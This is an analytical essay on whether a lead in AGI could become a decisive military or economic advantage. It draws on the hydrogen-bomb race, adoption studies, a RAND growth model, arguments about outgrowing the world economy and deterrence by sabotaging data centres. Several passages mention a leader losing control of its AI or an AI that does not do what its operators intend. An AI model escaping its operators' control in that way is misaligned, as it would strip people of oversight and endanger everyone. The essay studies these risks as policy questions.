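How far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in building a hydrogen bomb depends on how the bomb is defined, and the same is true of a lag in building AGI. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission and was about a twenty-fifth as powerful as the American device of 1952. Soviet scientists did not test a modern two-stage bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States.

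The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it did not dominate the world, partly because it had very few of them. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and for most of that time only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender. The Soviet army might also have overrun western Europe in response.

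American leaders did not try very hard to exploit their atomic monopoly either. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The US government instead offered in 1946 to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the offer. The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blocking the roads and railways into West Berlin in 1948, and the Americans and their allies responded by flying in supplies for almost a year.

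The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of an American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and factories.

The comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out the main reason to expect a lead in AI to grow, which is that an AI that could do research would help build its successor. American physicists got no help from the weapons of 1945 in designing the hydrogen bomb, and their lead shrank from four years to nine months. An AI developer could also copy a finished model onto all its chips at once, while the United States took three years to accumulate 50 bombs.

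Other differences favour the followers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The main techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think a determined state can match the best models within months. However, China's shortage of advanced chips suggests that these chips are at least a partial bottleneck.

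Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that nobody can mistake an atomic explosion, while no particular test result would prove that a company had built AGI. A company that didn't know it had crossed an important threshold might not exploit its advantage in time. But the lead could also last longer, because a rival might know nothing about an unreleased model, whereas the Soviet Union knew in August 1945 that it was behind and how urgently it had to catch up.

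### Adoption and national power

Even a long lead in invention might bring little power if other countries made better use of the technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this happened in earlier industrial revolutions. He thinks a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools or computers, through its whole economy, which requires large numbers of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. His view differs from the common theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

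In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, and by 1913 it made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. According to Ding, this was because American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. Japan similarly made most of the world's memory chips by the late 1980s, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. But American businesses used computers in more industries, helped by a larger supply of software engineers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

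Ding explains Britain's earlier rise in the same way. He emphasises iron machinery, which spread through many trades because Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build and adapt it. The usual explanation centres on cotton, the fastest-growing industry of the time.

AI Snake Oil applies the theory to AI and concludes that what matters is which country uses the technology better. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the United States was ahead because China lagged in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. By this reasoning, an American company could lose the race to AGI without the United States losing much power.

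These cases are good evidence against the idea that inventors automatically become dominant. They are less useful for judging a sudden military advantage, because each took decades and Ding measures success by economic leadership. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a 2023 study of military power and earlier general-purpose technologies by Ding and Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher. That study found it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

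AI also differs from machine tools and computers because it might do the engineers' work. A country that lacked engineers could then run AI ones instead of waiting a generation for its universities to train people. This would speed up adoption everywhere, including among the followers. The leader would gain most if its AI engineers were much better than those its rivals could run, or if it had far more chips to run them on. A country that used AI more widely for decades might still gain a lasting economic advantage, whoever had invented it.

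### Obstacles to rapid adoption

How quickly a leader could use its AI depends on how quickly organisations can change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users try them, and then people and organisations adapt. Each stage has its own delays, and a better model speeds up only some of the stages.

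Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half in 1919. The old factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with a big electric motor, and much more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building.

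Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. The chess program AlphaZero taught itself to play in a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing because a crash is much worse than a lost game. Hospitals also have good reason to be careful. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

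Suppose an army takes ten years to reorganise itself around a new kind of AI, and a rival gets the same AI six months later. The leader will have done a twentieth of the work when the rival starts, and a rival that reorganises 10% faster will finish first. AI would have to speed up the reorganisation twentyfold for the leader to finish by the time its rival starts.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users will set the pace, rather than cautious hospitals. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they can use a new model for research immediately. The reply cites one study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 51% of government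 employees used AI at least several times a week.

But surveys of use can be misleading. The reply also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Many of the others used AI for tasks such as transcribing notes. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. These figures are at least a year old, and current use is probably higher. Still, they show that access to a better model is not enough to change how people work.

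Kokotajlo's group has the stronger argument about whose adoption of AI matters. A company seeking a decisive lead would need only its own researchers and perhaps a few government agencies to adopt its AI, not hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change, and rely on better defences to limit that harm. Slow adoption therefore offers more protection against a sudden economic takeover than against a cyberattack.

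### Whether AI workers could remove the obstacles

The delays with electricity arose largely because people had to redesign factories, learn new skills and persuade their managers. AI workers able to do nearly all intellectual work could do much of this themselves, including rewriting old software, training staff, drafting safety documents and designing new production lines. Entrepreneurs could also start companies staffed mostly by AI, with few employees to retrain and no old procedures to replace. AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to also influence officials to cut red tape.

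The most serious challenge to the comparison with past technologies is that AI might help remove the obstacles to its own use, whereas a dynamo could not reorganise a factory. Some obstacles have already become smaller inside AI companies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic recently made about as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

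Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Better software alone would not overcome the institutional problems that have delayed its replacement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up the trials. But they do not treat these limits as permanent, and ask whether computer simulations and different rules could make testing faster.

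Self-driving cars are a harder case to judge. AI Futures Project argues that they took long to develop because AI needed a lot of data, and that better AI could learn from far less. It points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years watching the world and moving through it. Governments also let new drivers on the road knowing that some will crash, and may not allow the same for a new machine.

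People may also remain necessary for work that nobody can specify in advance. Narayanan expects AI to do any task that someone can describe clearly, while people do the vaguer work that connects the tasks. Software development provides some evidence for this. AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether customers are much better off. But these companies still employ people to decide what to build. A company that let AI decide this too would lose some human control but might remove the bottleneck.

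Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open about this weakness. In 2025, they thought AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but admitted that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the comparison with other technologies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In November, he and Kapoor started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani that will measure progress towards it. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people and organisations to limit how fast society changes.

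Even if AI workers removed most of the obstacles, they could do so for the followers too. A leader that could adopt AI in two months would benefit from a six-month lead, because it would finish four months before its rival started. If adoption still took two years, the rival would start when the leader was only a quarter of the way through. Two-month adoption is more plausible for hacking and AI research than for weapons and factories.

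### How far ahead a leader would have to be

Some arguments for racing imply that a particular level of AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone who had not reached it, even a rival one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap probably matters more. On their numbered scale of capability, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but have little hope of dominating one at level 29.

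They give several reasons why a gap of that size would be hard to achieve. Military strength depends partly on the number of weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how quickly AI could manufacture them. A leader would probably also need new weapons or much better strategy to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns and a follower can learn from the leader's models.

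A follower could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to level four or five would take longer than a few months. A country that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

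Because of these doubts, they lower the value of winning in their model of a race between two countries. A country's payoffs then depend on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 (previously 4) | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. This is correct only in a strict sense, because the table rates racing and holding back equally if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a government unsure of its rival's plans would have a reason to race. Their case against racing relies on a further claim, that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself. The numbers in the table are meant only to rank the outcomes.

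The 15-level gap is an illustration too, and the gap needed would depend on how the AI was used. Finding a single flaw that a rival had missed might take a model only slightly better than the rival's, while destroying all of a country's nuclear submarines before they could fire would take a far larger gap.

If research accelerated, even a 15-level gap could develop quickly. Suppose each level takes two months and the leader is six levels ahead, a lead of one year. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to speed up its research to one level a week. The rival, still a year away from that stage, continues at the old pace. The leader would be 15 levels ahead after about ten weeks.

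Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a large gap. They mainly respond that the leader might lose control of its AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. They also acknowledge that AI might help companies protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a rival that stole the model in the tenth week would close the gap immediately.

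## The view that a lead grows through the economy over years

Some researchers think a lead in AI could become decisive through the economy, because a rival that stole the leader's best model would still need chips to run it and businesses that knew how to use it. The leader would earn more from its AI, spend the money on more chips, and use them to improve its AI and deploy it more widely. Rivals could fall further behind every year even if their models were nearly as good.

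*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, models this idea mathematically. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but it describes a gap in wealth, which the leader may or may not be able to turn into power.

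### Four gaps between leader and follower

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or an alliance. Sytsma tracks four gaps between them:

- Quality (Q) is how productive each side's technology makes its workers, whether human or AI.
- Deployment (D) is how much AI adds to each side's workforce.
- Hardware (H) is how much AI each side's chips, data centres and power supply can run.
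- Capital (K) is the value of other equipment and buildings per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

The gap in income per person, Y, depends on the others:

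Y = 0.3K + 0.7(Q + D)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of national income. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and AI gives it twice as large an effective workforce. Its income will be about 2.6 times the follower's while the two have equal capital, and 4 times once investment has raised its capital in line with its higher productivity. If hardware is scarce, H replaces D in the equation, because AI can't produce anything without hardware to run on.

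### How the gaps change

Four equations give the yearly change in each gap:

dQ/dt = φ + λ₁Q + β × (the smaller of D and H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρQ + λ₂D − τ × (D − H, if D is larger)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

dK/dt = δ(Y − K)

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in quality, deployment and hardware, and they fade after a few months or years. If φ is 0.5 and nothing else affects quality, the leader's technology will be about 65% better than the follower's after a year.

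The λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in about five years. Sytsma always makes λ₂ and λ₃ negative but allows λ₁ to be positive. A positive λ₁ represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research and so widens the quality gap further.

The other terms link the gaps to one another. β measures how much the leader learns from wide use of its AI, which produces data and experience that improve the next model. ρ measures how much improvements in AI encourage deployment, since businesses prefer cheaper, more reliable systems. The two effects reinforce each other, forming a "flywheel".

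μ measures how strongly a higher income increases the leader's hardware advantage. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, τ pulls deployment back towards that limit. The leader also learns only from AI that is actually running, which is why the quality equation uses the smaller of D and H. Lastly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at δ, the rate at which old equipment wears out, between 7% and 12% a year.

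### Fast or slow capital, plentiful or scarce hardware

Sytsma considers four cases, which combine two assumptions about capital with two about hardware. Capital either adjusts to higher productivity immediately or follows the slow equation above. The leader either has all the hardware it wants or has too little to deploy as much AI as it would like.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
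| Fast capital | Quality and deployment can drive each other up, and income follows at once | Chips limit deployment, but income can pay for more chips |
| Slow capital | Quality and deployment can still drive each other up, but income follows with a delay | Income rises more slowly, so it takes longer to pay for more chips |

An economy can move from one case to another. For example, a leader might begin with spare chips and run short as more businesses adopt its AI.

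Slow capital delays a growing lead but can't stop it. Capital has no effect on quality or deployment when hardware is plentiful. If hardware is scarce, capital affects how soon the leader can buy more of it, but doesn't change the condition for the lead to keep growing.

### When a lead feeds on itself

The simplest case has fast capital and plentiful hardware. Once the head start has faded, only two equations matter:

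dQ/dt = λ₁Q + βD

dD/dt = ρQ + λ₂D

Suppose λ₁ is −0.2 and λ₂ is −0.3, so each gap would close by itself. Suppose also that β and ρ, the rates at which each gap widens the other, are both 0.3. If the quality gap stayed at 1, the deployment gap would settle at 1, where better technology adds 0.3 a year and the follower's catching up removes 0.3. But a deployment gap of 1 adds 0.3 a year to the quality gap, which would otherwise shrink by only 0.2 a year, so both gaps grow.

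If β and ρ are both 0.2 instead, the deployment gap settles at 0.67. That adds 0.13 a year to the quality gap, less than the 0.2 it loses, so both gaps close.

In general, the deployment gap settles at ρ/|λ₂| times the quality gap and adds βρ/|λ₂| times the quality gap each year. The lead grows if this is more than the quality gap loses by itself, which happens when:

βρ > λ₁λ₂

In the example, λ₁λ₂ is 0.06. The lead grows if both cross-effects are 0.3, because their product, 0.09, is larger than 0.06. It fades if both are 0.2, because their product is only 0.04. This agrees with the condition that Sytsma states in matrix form and applies in his Appendix A. For the gaps to close, λ₁ + λ₂ must be negative and λ₁λ₂ − βρ must be positive. The sum is −0.5 in both cases, but the difference is −0.03 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

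If both gaps grow at the same rate, g, the two equations give (g − λ₁)(g − λ₂) = βρ. The larger solution is 0.054 with the stronger cross-effects and −0.044 with the weaker ones, so the gaps eventually grow by about 5% a year or shrink by about 4%. Even a self-reinforcing lead can therefore take a long time to matter. With the stronger cross-effects, a twofold income lead would take about 35 years to become hundredfold.

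When hardware is scarce, the lead grows if:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Suppose λ₁ is −0.2, λ₃ is −0.3 and β is 0.5. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. If μ is only 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.05, so the lead fades. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader if the leader spends enough of its extra income on getting more chips.

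### Results of the simulations

Nobody knows the values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He based some ranges on history. For deployment, he used smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10% to 50% of people. For β and ρ, he found no precedent and allowed any value from 0 to 1.

The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. Sytsma counted how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open that gap in 20 years.

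| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap. In another 28%, the lead was self-reinforcing but stayed below a hundredfold, and in 21% the follower caught up.

With fast capital, a head start eight times as long raised the share of hundredfold gaps by only 16 percentage points. It hardly changed how often the follower caught up, because that depends on whether the effects linking the gaps are strong enough. By this account, a three-month lead could be decisive under some economic conditions, while a two-year lead would fade under others.

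Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In 80 others, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. The cycle of use and improvement was enough by itself in only two, partly because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma's newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

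Sytsma's main conclusion is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. The algebra supports this, because a lead always grows when λ₁ is positive and can grow when it is negative. But the simulations suggest that such an advantage is unlikely without an explosion. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500.

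The figure of about half is therefore not an estimate of how likely such a gap is. It would have been about one in twenty if Sytsma had drawn λ₁ only from negative values. His definition also covers some modest leads. In the runs where the lead was self-reinforcing but did not reach a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more data centres. "Ecosystem containment" means limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

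| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial, without one | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without one | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

In an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold income gaps if the follower began while the gap was still small, about twice as many as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. Without an explosion, it can't work much better, because strong denial begun at a fivefold gap already worked 93% of the time.

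The policies did poorly against intelligence explosions partly because they were mild. Even strong denial lowered λ₁ by only 0.06. When that took λ₁ from 0.30 to 0.24, the explosion continued almost as before. A follower that could seriously disrupt the leader's research might do much better. But a follower can deny the leader only what it controls, and many countries control nothing the leader needs.

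The success of denial without an explosion also fits poorly with Sytsma's definition. If the follower could feasibly prevent 93% of these hundredfold gaps, even after falling far behind, most of those leads were not decisive.

### Testing the assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour and may be up to 16 times as productive as a person, because it could work about four times as many hours and, at the top of his range, be four times as efficient. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, shows how much growth estimates depend on full replacement. In most of the studies it reviews, AI replaces only part of human work and raises total output by between 1% and 45%, usually over about ten years. In a 2001 calculation by Robin Hanson, AI does all the work and output grows by 45% every year.

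In an appendix, Sytsma treats AI as an imperfect substitute for people. If the two contribute equally, 10% more AI labour adds only about 5% to the effective workforce, which weakens every effect that depends on deployment. A decisive advantage is still possible, but the appendix considers only cases in which AI can replace people fairly easily. If some essential work still needed people, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, adding more AI would eventually achieve almost nothing.

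The gap can also grow without limit in the model. If λ₁ is 0.25 and nothing else affects quality, a twofold quality lead becomes fourfold in about three years, 16-fold in under six and 256-fold in just over eight. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

His upper limit for λ₁ is questionable too. He bases it on an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve about four times as fast. He assumes half of this progress counts towards quality and a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But this figure is already the speed at which the quality gap would grow, and the model multiplies λ₁ by the size of the gap to get that speed. The model's speed matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as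 good as the follower's. When the lead is larger, the model makes the gap grow faster than the estimate implies.

Investors seem to expect much slower growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from companies' spending that investors expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the leader grew at that rate and the follower did not grow at all, the leader would be less than four times as rich after 20 years.

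The reinvestment term, μ, is easier to compare with current spending. Sytsma's range corresponds to investing 0.3% to 10% of national output in AI hardware each year. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), Epoch AI puts the American figure at about 0.8% in early 2026. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) projects that data centres could need 3.6% a year through 2032. Both figures are in the lower half of Sytsma's range, where hardware is less likely to make a lead decisive.

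Sytsma's reinvestment loop also assumes that income from AI pays for more hardware. But companies increasingly rely on outside investors and private lenders, according to Columbia Business School. A leader can therefore build data centres before its AI has earned the money, but so can a follower with good credit. In the United States as a whole, investment in data centres tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's release, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of output because other spending fell, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*.

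Sytsma leaves out trade in goods and services between the two economies, but trade already spreads some of the gains, because American spending on AI raises incomes in the countries that supply it. 高 (2026), in *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*, reports an estimate that about half the world's AI-related trade passes through China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia. South Korea's exports were 62.9% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of chips and computers.

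Other countries have gained much less. The International Monetary Fund has warned that the benefits of the boom are concentrating in a small group (Patel, 2026, *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns*). According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, weak electricity supplies, skills and institutions prevent many countries from turning access to AI into higher productivity. This supports Sytsma's decision to treat deployment separately from quality.

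Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and does what its operators intend. If it doesn't, the leader has more to lose than the follower, because it deploys AI earlier and more widely.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson suggests that one country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. At present, a country can use its output to build more machines but not to create more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could do both, and the new workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the largest economy would grow fastest.

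Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year. The larger one is about 14 years ahead. If growth later accelerates and both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one.

Trade complicates this argument because countries that trade freely tend to grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would first need more than half of world output. He thinks AI could make this possible, citing the eightfold rise in Britain's share between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73% of world output. But the comparison is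 weak, because Britain's share rose only from 1% to 8%, and the rise took four centuries.

An alliance would need to increase its share of world output less than a single country would. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output, though they would lose that majority if even Australia left.

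No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country might accept this if its economy was growing fast enough. If output doubled every year, the economy would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a country might also withdraw from trade gradually instead.

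The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. Competing American companies would therefore want to sell their AI abroad. Workers in Germany might learn from it how to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson thinks such a ban is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

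Members of such an alliance might worry about being excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal parties allied and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the alliance together.

Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, he argued that engineers, like the spies he had discussed earlier, would still work at human speed, so the leader's products would be obsolete by the time they had copied them. Davidson replied that the other countries would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo answered that AI from six months earlier would be far too weak to keep up.

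Their disagreement depends largely on how quickly robots and factories could multiply. Davidson expects that AI software will eventually improve more slowly, which would let other countries obtain equally good AI. If building up industry took many more years, those countries would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the leader to own more than half the world's useful machinery by then. He suggested that even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, but conceded that the United States could probably use its far greater computing power to catch up.

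A single company would find it harder. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of equipment and buildings that keeps its lead in AI for nine more months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson first estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI would keep improving after AGI, but he would still bet against the company.

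Any of these leads could disappear once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

Even a permanent economic lead might not give a country power over its rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted he had overlooked this, but thinks a large enough economic lead would eventually produce technology that could disable those weapons.

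## The view that a leader could not safely use its lead

Some people doubt that anyone could safely use a lead in AI to dominate a rival, partly because nuclear weapons let much poorer countries resist the United States. A rival that feared defeat might also attack the leader's data centres before the AI was ready, and the leader might lose control of its own AI. Some of those who worry about these dangers want countries to agree not to race. Others want a longer lead, so that the leader has time to slow down and make its AI safe.

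### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would not wait for a leader to overpower them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They expect a stand-off, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

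Proponents of this view reason that a state with the only superintelligence could overpower every other state, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project. Stopping it would be much easier than matching it, because data centres are large, fragile and dependent on power and cooling. If every state knows this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so none should start one.

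Sabotage could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a rival could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, then fire missiles at the site, and finally threaten other targets. To limit this escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear how they would respond to a dangerous project. They also recommend inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

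Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to come before the leader finishes its AI, so a rival would have to notice the danger in time. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would be almost impossible to hide, because its construction sites, energy use, suppliers and researchers would all leave traces. But these traces mainly show that a country is building AI, which everybody already knows, and reveal little about how capable the AI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A rival might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake an ordinary training run for one and attack it.

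It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. If a rival chose an early trigger, it would have to attack companies much like today's. If it waited until the leader's AI was obviously pulling far ahead of everyone else's, it might have only weeks to act, and the AI might already be able to defend its data centres against hackers.

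Even a successful attack might not gain the rival much time. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and carried on. An AI developer could also recover if it kept copies of its model in several places. If an attack shortened a six-month lead by one month, the rival would have to attack again or turn to missiles, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power.

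Katzke and Futerman think a rival might take that risk if it believed it could keep the war limited and that the alternative was permanent defeat. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which countries that were behind regularly started direct military conflicts. Players in a game lose nothing by starting a war, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

Sabotage would more plausibly delay a leader than deter everyone from trying. The leader could also sabotage its rivals, and its better AI would probably make it better at hacking than they are.

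### What it would take to defeat nuclear retaliation

A leader that finished its AI undisturbed would still face countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China, but would not risk losing a major city to do so. To dominate China, it would need to be confident of stopping almost every warhead.

Rendall and colleagues report that analysts fear AI could prevent retaliation by locating and destroying the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence that stops every missile. An attacker would have to find all the submarines at about the same time, because any that survived could fire.

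Suppose the enemy has 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025. If a surprise attack destroys 95% of them and missile defences stop 90% of the rest, an average of three get through. To reduce that average to one, the attack and the defences would each have to be about 96% effective. For a 99% chance that none got through, each would have to be about 99.6% effective, if each warhead's success were independent of the others'. In practice it would not be, since one unnoticed flaw in the defences could let many through at once.

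The leader could not rehearse such an attack in full, so it would have to trust its AI's prediction that the attack would work. The enemy could also respond with decoys, extra launchers or quieter submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures.

Hacking the enemy's communications to block an order to retaliate would require much less new equipment. But a country that feared this could give submarine crews advance permission to retaliate, or automate the decision. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues warn that automation might appeal to weaker states that were falling behind. A growing lead in AI could therefore make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

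A lead might be dangerous even if it could never protect the leader from nuclear retaliation. A country that wrongly feared a disarming attack might fire first in a crisis. Because AI is hard to measure, two countries could also go to war, each expecting to win.

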